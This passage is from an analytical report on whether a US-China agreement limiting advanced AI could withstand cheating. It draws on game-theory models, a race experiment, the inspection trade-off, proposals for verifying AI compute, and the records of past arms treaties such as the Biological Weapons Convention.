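With Axelrod's payoffs, the right-hand side is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 for a delay of six quarters and 0.48 for seven, so A holds back in the first case and cheats in the second:

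| Detection delay | Value of cheating | Value of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 14.0 | 30 |
| 2 quarters | 17.6 | 30 |
| 4 quarters | 23.8 | 30 |
| 6 quarters | 28.7 | 30 |
| 7 quarters | 30.9 | 30 |

A year and a half is a fairly generous limit, but it depends on the inputs. If cheating is worth 9 instead of 5, A will comply only if the delay is two quarters or less. If δ falls to 0.8, perhaps because A's leader doubts he will be in office for long, the limit is three quarters. A more patient state, with a δ of 0.95, would comply even with a delay of 13 quarters.

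Permanent retaliation is also a drastic threat, since one false alarm would end the agreement for good. If B detects cheating quickly, a milder threat is enough. When B finds out after two quarters, it can make A's cheating unprofitable by racing for three quarters and then returning to the agreement. When B takes four quarters to find out, it has to race for eight. Axelrod's tournaments persuaded him that responding quickly works better than being slow to anger, which he had expected to recommend. He concluded that an arms agreement can be stable only if the parties detect violations before too many accumulate.

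In principle, sufficiently patient states can cooperate despite any finite delay in detection. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) extends the folk theorem to fixed delays, and *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends it to random delays. With Axelrod's payoffs, a five-year delay requires a discount factor (δ) of about 0.97 per quarter, which is demanding but not absurd.

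The condition covers only the cheater's incentive, and the victim may fare far worse. With a delay of six quarters, A would get 28.7 by cheating, slightly less than the 30 it gets by holding back. But B would get only 5.3, because it would receive nothing for six quarters and 1 per quarter thereafter. If A slightly misjudges its own interest and cheats, B bears most of the loss. A cautious government would therefore want a much shorter delay than the formula allows.

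### When the cheater can win first

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. Axelrod assumes that neither player can eliminate the other or leave the game. That was reasonable for senators trading votes, one of his examples, but it may be false for states developing superintelligence.

Suppose B would take two quarters to detect a violation, and in that time A might build a system that leaves B permanently unable to respond. If A succeeds, it keeps getting 5 every quarter. If it fails, both states race and get 1 every quarter. A does better to cheat if its chance of success is above 38%. If detection takes six quarters, a 6% chance is enough. Patience makes cheating less attractive, but even a state that valued the distant future as much as the present would do better to cheat if its chance of success were above 50%.

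The speed of the final stage of development therefore matters as much as the speed of detection. An agreement that exposed a secret project within one year would leave time to respond if the project needed three years to turn a lead into a victory, but would be nearly useless if it needed only three months, however severe the promised retaliation. Katzke and Futerman thought a decisive advantage would require a very sudden leap in capability, and the threat of later punishment deters least in that case.

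### Pacing behind a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models a repeated contest that resembles AI development more closely. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and each firm's capability is the sum of its past development. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research or institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than a race. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Beyond it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk may grow the further that firm goes past it. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*.

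A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Whether the firms race depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make an endless race, starting from the threshold, worth what it is actually worth. There are three ranges:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing from a level start at the threshold is not.
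- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

When α is 2, β is 1 and the safety threshold moves at a speed *g* of 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms that keep pace with the threshold give up less growth. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, and greater patience can also help.

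In the middle range, the firms are in a kind of stag hunt, and neither can bring about joint pacing by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races regardless. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing, a small loss but enough to make it race.

In the lowest range, the firms don't want an agreement, because both earn more by racing even after they allow for the danger. But Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as a cost of disaster, so the firms could be content with a race that the rest of the world would strongly oppose.

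Retaliation works here much as it does for Axelrod. The threat to race forever after any departure can sustain joint pacing if each firm does at least as well under joint pacing as in a joint race, and if the risk never exceeds the upper boundary, however far ahead of safety the firms get. This assumes each firm sees the other's progress immediately. But AI firms use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, during which a rival cannot see new capabilities. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts, and the rival cannot close the gap if the cheater keeps racing at full speed.

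The effect is easiest to see when the risk is the same everywhere beyond the threshold. With the numbers above, a *g* of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, their formula gives these limits:

| Rate of disaster beyond the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The time units are arbitrary, but firms can sustain pacing under more secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a cheater expects less time to enjoy its lead. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so reducing secrecy makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

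Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The main obstacle to applying them there is that nobody in the model can win outright. A firm that falls behind earns less, but it can always race in reply, so the model leaves out the case in which retaliation fails. In the model, a hidden system is also harmless until release, but a real unreleased system could cause a disaster or help build its successor. Finally, both firms know where the safety threshold is, while Washington and Beijing may disagree about that.

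Faster information can even do harm, according to a companion paper from July, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If the news travels too slowly, both firms can end up racing forever, because a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Fast news removes that equilibrium when both firms know the other is rational. The result can change when each firm fears that its rival is a "crazy" type that will never stop. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units of time, both can still agree to stop at once. With somewhat faster news, each prefers to keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. Stopping first becomes worthwhile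 only when the average delay falls below about 0.56.

This reversal occurs only at moderate levels of trust, and it applies to firms that wait for proof before stopping. It is a much stronger reason to agree in advance on who stops when than to leave violations hidden once both sides have stopped.

### An experiment with paired volunteers

These models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Volunteers recruited online were paired, and each played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A safe choice earned 1 point if the rival also chose safe and 0.6 if the rival chose unsafe. An unsafe choice earned 2.4 points against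 a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

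The round payoffs are not a prisoner's dilemma, since two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. The prize and the setback change that. If both players stick to one choice throughout a race of average length, a player can expect:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
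| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, the players have nothing to gain from joint restraint. At 60% and 90%, the table shows a stag hunt. But players could switch in any round, and against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe move puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 60% maximum, that move carries a risk of only about 7%. Retaliation cannot fix this weakness, because a small violation can be enough to win.

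Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for gambling in a separate task to predict their unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and 64% of the time in a group the researchers added later with a maximum risk of 10%.

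The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This held across the different regressions. The main ones cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The finding deserves less confidence because it comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that nobody predicted in advance.

The evidence is weaker for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. In the simpler regressions, position had no clear effect. In a fuller one, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but only when both players had just played safe. That result barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.048) and lost it when the regression left out players' first-round choices.

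The experiment shows that strangers with no ideology or history of conflict often take risks when their rivals do, but it can't show why. A player who matches an unsafe move may be punishing it, as Tit for Tat would, or trying to keep up. Matching unsafe moves could deter a violation if the rival expected it, but it could also turn one lapse into a race. The regressions also don't establish that one move caused the next, because both players' choices reflect everything that happened earlier in their race.

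Governments differ from these volunteers in ways that could push the result in either direction. They have advisers, allies and the means to negotiate, but they also have to satisfy armies and voters, and they would have far more to lose than a few pounds. The setback in the experiment hit only the winner, while the AI disaster at issue would hit both sides. The volunteers also saw their rival's choice after every round, so the experiment did not test how people behave when a rival can cheat in secret.

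## Why rivals find it hard to accept inspection

To find out whether a rival is cheating in secret, a state has to spy on it or send in inspectors. Good inspection would remove much of the need for trust, because the state could see for itself whether its rival was cheating. Yet rivals have seldom accepted it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) blames a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base, so a state may turn inspectors away even if it has no banned missiles.

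### What a deal has to satisfy

In Coe and Vaynman's model, B can arm and A watches, though they find similar results when both can arm. In each period, B can secretly try to arm. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ, and everyone notices a success. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ. A deal saves a surplus *S*, the value that arming or conflict would otherwise destroy, and A can use this surplus to reward B for holding back. *G* is how much better off B would be armed than caught and punished, and δ is again the weight on the next period. If A relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

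δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because the attempt succeeds and everyone notices or because it fails and A catches it. The right-hand side is B's expected gain from the attempt, minus its cost.

Suppose δ is 0.95, λ is 0.05, *k* is 0.1, the surplus is 3 and the gain from arming is 12. B's temptation is then 0.95 × 0.05 × 12 − 0.1 = 0.47. If A detects 10% of failed attempts, B expects to lose only 0.41 by cheating, which is less than the temptation, so no deal is possible. At 15%, B expects to lose 0.55, and the deal holds. The break-even detection rate is about 12%.

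Those percentages apply in every period, so the overall chance of detection grows the longer a state keeps trying. Even so, at a 15% detection rate per period, a state that kept trying would have a 26% chance of arming before A caught it.

If A can't see enough from outside, B can let inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed only whether B was arming, some level of it would make a deal possible, however strong B's temptation to arm. Even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly, perfect monitoring would leave A no worse off than without a deal, because A would see the violation immediately and could respond as fast as it could have without one. This assumes that the deal doesn't weaken A's ability to respond, which an AI pause might do, since A would have stopped its own programme too.

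Real inspections reveal other things, so a deal also has to meet what Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. B's openness must not help A so much that A would rather exploit it, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than keep the deal. Let *W* be A's payoff from a conflict while B is open to inspection, *N* be B's payoff once armed, and *V* be B's payoff without a deal. The requirement is

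1 + δ*W* − *k* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1 / (1 − δ).

The right-hand side is the total benefit the two states can divide, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. The left-hand side is what A could gain by exploiting B's openness plus what B could gain by expelling the inspectors and arming. If that sum exceeds 20, no division of the benefits can satisfy both states.

To continue the example, suppose that without inspection a conflict would be worth 13 to A and 4 to B, and that B would have 16 once armed. These figures match the surplus of 3 and the gain of 12. Under the security requirement, inspection can then raise the value of a conflict to A from 13 to at most about 15.5. If the inspectors learn enough to raise it to 16, no deal is possible, however good they are at catching cheats.

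Openness can also make a deal need more inspection. If openness raises A's prospects to 14.5 and cuts B's to 3, the detection rate has to be about 18% instead of 12%. This is because A now has a better alternative to the deal, so A will offer B less to keep the deal.

Coe and Vaynman add in the appendix to their article that, without a deal, state B keeps inspectors out even when everyone knows it is arming. B does this to protect its prospects in a conflict, so refusing inspectors is weak evidence of a hidden programme.

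### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors tried to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence couldn't establish this from outside the country. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

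Only very intrusive inspection could have satisfied Washington, and it would have put Saddam in danger. The United States was secretly helping his opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

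Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspection and the war would not have happened. The evidence for Iraq's motive is good, since captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests threatened the regime. The claim that openness would have prevented the war is harder to support, because a government that was trying to overthrow Saddam may have wanted more than his disarmament.

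Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of capital ships (the largest warships) without inspections. A battleship was enormous, took years to build and usually stood in an open yard, so spies and newspapers could follow its construction. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but the British Admiralty thought they would soon notice a large one. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that heavy armour, large guns and unusual construction methods made warships easy to tell from merchant ships.

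Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Conscription allowed an army to expand quickly, and a factory that made civil aircraft could soon turn to bombers. Inspection would have worked, because the Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and both Britain and France thought the supervision effective. But Britain refused to be inspected itself. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers also worried that France might learn enough to stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would find out too much about the defences of the Philippines.

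During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could count from outside the other's territory. In 1964 they failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles because the Americans wanted inspections on Soviet soil. In 1972 they signed the first strategic arms limitation agreements (SALT I), which needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s, the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but by the early 1970s they kept many missiles in underground silos, which the space programme did not use. Both explanations are probably right, because counting these missiles from space required satellites that could see silos and missiles that were kept in them.

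Satellites could not keep track of intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, so an agreement on those missiles needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated this whole class of land-based missiles. The Soviets could still have hidden some violations, but both sides thought the checks were good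 enough.

The Soviet change of mind came soon after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that used to rely on informal understandings hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while states that expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. The United States and China expect deception, so by this argument a change of leader in either country could make them more willing to try intrusive inspection.

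Coe and Vaynman deliberately chose three varied cases, whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure shows how much was at stake, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal. The cases show that governments with very different politics had the same worry, and that a better-designed inspection could ease it.

### Why some technologies are harder to inspect

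Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to something civilian, and when a state keeps other secrets in the same place. Vaynman and Volpe develop this into a theory of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both military and civilian uses. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell those uses apart, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else the inspectors will see. Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves:

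| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships, aircraft and tanks: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and spacecraft: almost no deals |

Inspection is easier to accept when a technology is largely separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, as nuclear technology is. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but a visit reveals little about anything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear industry. But they raised no wider military danger, and they recognised that inspections would reassure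 Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

For technologies in the bottom right of the table, inspectors would have to look closely and would see too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Their main example is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In the late 1970s, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space. Talks failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

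### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to look alike from outside, so an inspector would need access to their inner workings. Because AI will be part of so many weapons and industries, that access could expose secrets about all of them. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. They would prefer leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" whose members make their military AI recognisable, for example with digital watermarks, dedicated chips or separate networks.

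Such labels might make declared military systems easier to monitor. But they wouldn't prove that unlabelled systems were civilian, and they wouldn't limit how capable AI became, which is the main concern of people who want to contain superintelligence.

The dead-zone prediction is also less secure for AI than for spacecraft. Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that enhance weapons but are not weapons themselves, such as electricity, from their data. They put AI in this group, so their forecast for it extrapolates from weapons to a kind of technology they did not study. They admit that states may lack treaties on such technologies partly because they had little to gain from limiting them.

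More importantly, their argument is mostly about restricting the military *uses* of AI. Inspectors would not have to tell military training runs from civilian ones if an agreement limited all very large training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Coe and Vaynman note a similar option in the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could probably have checked such a ban, but the economy would have lost all the benefits of the vehicles. A cap on the largest AI systems would likewise be easier to verify than a ban on military AI, but it would give up civilian benefits. Integration would remain a problem, because a data centre may hold commercial and military secrets even if the inspector only wants to know the size of a training run.

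In an essay in the same collection, James Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A strike to disarm a nuclear rival would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance, and the rival could find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements become easier to meet. B would gain less by secretly building advanced AI, and A would gain less from what its inspectors saw, because neither could safely attack the other.

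Fearon doesn't draw that conclusion about inspection, and he is cautious about agreements. He thinks the United States and China may share an interest in keeping individuals and small groups from using AI to make chemical and biological weapons. But he expects the dual-use problem to be far worse than it was for nuclear technology, because wide scientific access to AI brings enormous benefits and prohibited work is hard to monitor.

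### What an AI agreement could check

Most proposals for verifying limits on AI begin with compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because the most advanced AI requires it. An article in War on the Rocks adds that data centres and their power sources are visible, as battleships were. But Miles Brundage, who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, doubts that outside signals alone could show whether a data centre's owners were using it for authorised work. Spying might therefore be enough to verify a limit on the number of large data centres, but verifying a limit on what they compute would need some cooperation from the inspected state.

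Counting and locating chips is among the least intrusive forms of cooperation. Trusted servers at known places can send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive. Export authorities don't yet use it, but they could with existing technology. They could also check whether a buyer's stated use for its chips fits its line of business, which is a relatively established practice. Auditing how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer would be more invasive. These checks ease the trade-off between inspection and secrecy because they show where chips are or who uses them, but not what anyone has trained an AI system to do. Governments could try them under export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

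Undeclared chips are a separate problem. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a single analysis of open sources suggests that outsiders can detect a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Nobody has established how small a facility can be and still be detected. The paper also leaves open how the United States and China would check that each was enforcing the rules at home.

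Checking declared training runs would reveal more, so it needs more protection for secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres. The two sides would also build a jointly verified data centre that could run computations without exposing the data. The devices could record digital fingerprints of the work (short codes that change if the data change). The shared centre could then repeat some of the work and report only whether the fingerprints matched. This would be an AI equivalent of the sensor in the INF negotiations, which identified banned missiles without revealing how the others worked.

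Inspection devices are a weak point because each side has to believe that they report accurately and don't leak secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides trust. The method produces raw evidence of how the chips were used, and other tools would be needed to determine whether that use broke a rule. It is still a research proposal and covers only declared compute.

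Human inspectors are the most familiar option, and how much they threaten security depends on what they examine. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets out several levels of verification. Inspectors could start by reviewing safety commitments and compliance records, then test how models behave. The report also suggests exploring technical verification, such as certified hardware and privacy-preserving audits. Reviewing records and testing behavior reveals less about the models than examining their internals, but it also provides weaker evidence of compliance.

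A third party could see more and tell each government only whether the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could in principle avoid the trade-off. But after what happened in Iraq, it would be hard for both governments to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it.

Hardware and cryptographic proofs could replace some inspectors. War on the Rocks describes chips that could certify how they had been used without revealing details of the training process. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* lists other mechanisms, including chips that need a special licence to run and chips that cannot join large clusters. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require advanced American AI chips to verify their location. If they worked, such proofs would ease the trade-off the most, because nobody would have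 to enter the building or read the code.

A chip that can enforce a treaty may also create a new vulnerability for the country using it. Brundage suggests that governments could respond to violations by remotely deactivating hardware, though he says the design would have to protect privacy and security. China would have reason to refuse chips that Washington could switch off in a crisis. A mechanism that only reports how chips are used would be easier to accept than one that also controls their use.

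All of these methods suit large data centres better than weapons. The Oxford Martin researchers expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. The nuclear test ban of 1963, which War on the Rocks cites as a precedent, left out underground tests because they required intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly begin with large training runs and leave out military drones.

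An inspection system that is good enough at first might not stay that way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause on frontier AI in which a country may secretly keep going. Cooperation is possible when the burden of the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance is no greater than either country's gain from the pause. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would take less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond after detecting it. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is possible only through month 18.9. The exact month depends on the example, but inspections would have to become quicker or more thorough as the pause went on. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement limits how much inspections could be tightened.

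In November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers jointly recommended turning broad safety goals into specific claims that somebody can check (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They acknowledge that some of the mechanisms are less mature than others, and they think finding arrangements that both countries can accept will take more research, testing and work with governments and companies.

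The two countries could do some of that research together before agreeing on any limits. Shih and colleagues discuss what it would take for both to trust such research. Joint work on AI verification devices would let each side check for itself that the devices reveal violations and little else.

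## How past arms agreements fared against cheating and withdrawal

States have broken many arms agreements, and a writer for the Hoover Institution claims that "the history of arms control agreements is the history of violations". Defenders of arms control reply that states keep most treaties most of the time. Counting how often states comply doesn't show whether treaties work, because it leaves out what states would have done without them.

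### Why good compliance can mean little

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Suppose a state plans to build 100 missiles. If a treaty allows it 120, it will comply perfectly, but the treaty will have achieved nothing. If the treaty allows only 60 and the state secretly builds 70, it has cheated, but it has still built 30 fewer missiles than it planned.

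Downs and his colleagues argued that compliance is high mainly because most treaties are shallow. A deeper treaty makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a harsher punishment. In the earlier repeated game, a victim that took two quarters to notice cheating could deter it by threatening to race for three quarters. If cheating gains the cheater 9 points a quarter instead of 5, the threatened race has to last twelve quarters.

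Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, the leading figures of what Downs and his colleagues called the managerial school, had argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states seldom set out to cheat. In their view, a state usually falls short because the treaty is ambiguous, because it lacks the money or skill to comply, or because change takes time. They therefore recommended information, talks and practical help over sanctions, which are costly and which governments rarely impose. They also argued that negotiating a treaty and living with it can change what a state wants. If so, a treaty that looks shallow may have changed a state's behavior before anyone measured its effect. Some treaties also start shallow and deepen later, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did.

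That is a fair reply for treaties on pollution or trade, but it is much less reassuring for weapons, where a few deliberate violations can matter more than many honest mistakes.

### What the datasets can and cannot show

The largest collections of arms agreements mostly record what the agreements say. Vaynman counts about 225 agreements since 1713 and studies why some have more monitoring than others. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they have. Nearly 40% have none. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. These figures don't measure how often states cheat.

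Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, comes closer by rating results. He took 22 legally binding agreements between rivals since the First World War and scored each from 0 to 1, according to how long it lasted, whether it was still in use, and whether its members went to war and why. He then looked for combinations of conditions that went with success or failure. Overall, 13 agreements succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. His scores look very different once we separate the agreements that limited national forces and involved rival great powers:

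| Type of agreement | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National limits involving rival great powers | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| All others | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A limit on American and Chinese AI would belong in the top row. The two successes in that row are the settlements after the Second World War, which Lippert says worked mostly for reasons unrelated to arms control, and the 1990 treaty on German unification. Many of the other successes kept troops out of islands, straits or ceasefire zones, which usually restricts a great power less than limiting its whole army or navy. Lippert also found that agreements involving rival great powers were more likely to fail if no outside body helped run them.

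With only 22 cases, one or two different scores could change the pattern. The scores also measure whether an agreement survived more than whether the parties obeyed it. The 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia counts as a full success, although Georgia and the European Union accuse Russia of never pulling its troops back as the plan required. But Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, suggests that critics overlook successes because nobody talks about agreements that cause no trouble. Few people discuss the 1920 treaty that demilitarised Spitsbergen, for example.

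A broader survey, Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), is more encouraging. It lists 44 attempts to restrain weapons, from ancient India to the present, and rates only six as outright failures. But its clear successes include bans on weapons on the Moon and in Antarctica, which Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge worked partly because such weapons had little military value. This is consistent with the argument of Downs and his colleagues. Scharre and Lamberth also rate the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", though one of those exceptions was enormous.

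### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. It has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention but expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty took effect. In 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak. By his account, a single plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months of wartime production.

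In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Émigrés brought news of the outbreak to the West within months, and the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, but for years outsiders could not prove what had happened. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the American government on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) recounts that by 1984 the United States had formally concluded that the Soviets were running an offensive programme in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

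The best evidence came from people. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Meselson then took a team to the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died further along the same line.

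Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the convention entered into force. In the repeated game with Axelrod's payoffs, the threat of retaliation after such a delay would deter only a government that discounted the future by less than about 1.2% a quarter. Because the treaty had no inspectors, its members had to rely on an accident and a defector to learn of cheating, and they could not plan for either.

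Even so, the convention survived the violation. The United States had renounced germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, and did not take them up again. Alibek wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections, partly because it feared they would expose its defence and commercial secrets. In 2019 it still could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted what remained of the old programme, according to extracts from its findings published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

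### Landmines and a holdout next door

In 2022, Scharre and Lamberth counted 164 member states in the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, but Russia, China and the United States had not joined. Members had removed or destroyed more than 53 million anti-personnel mines by then. Scharre and Lamberth still thought the ban put pressure on outsiders, and they mention an American pledge in 2014 not to use such mines except on the Korean Peninsula.

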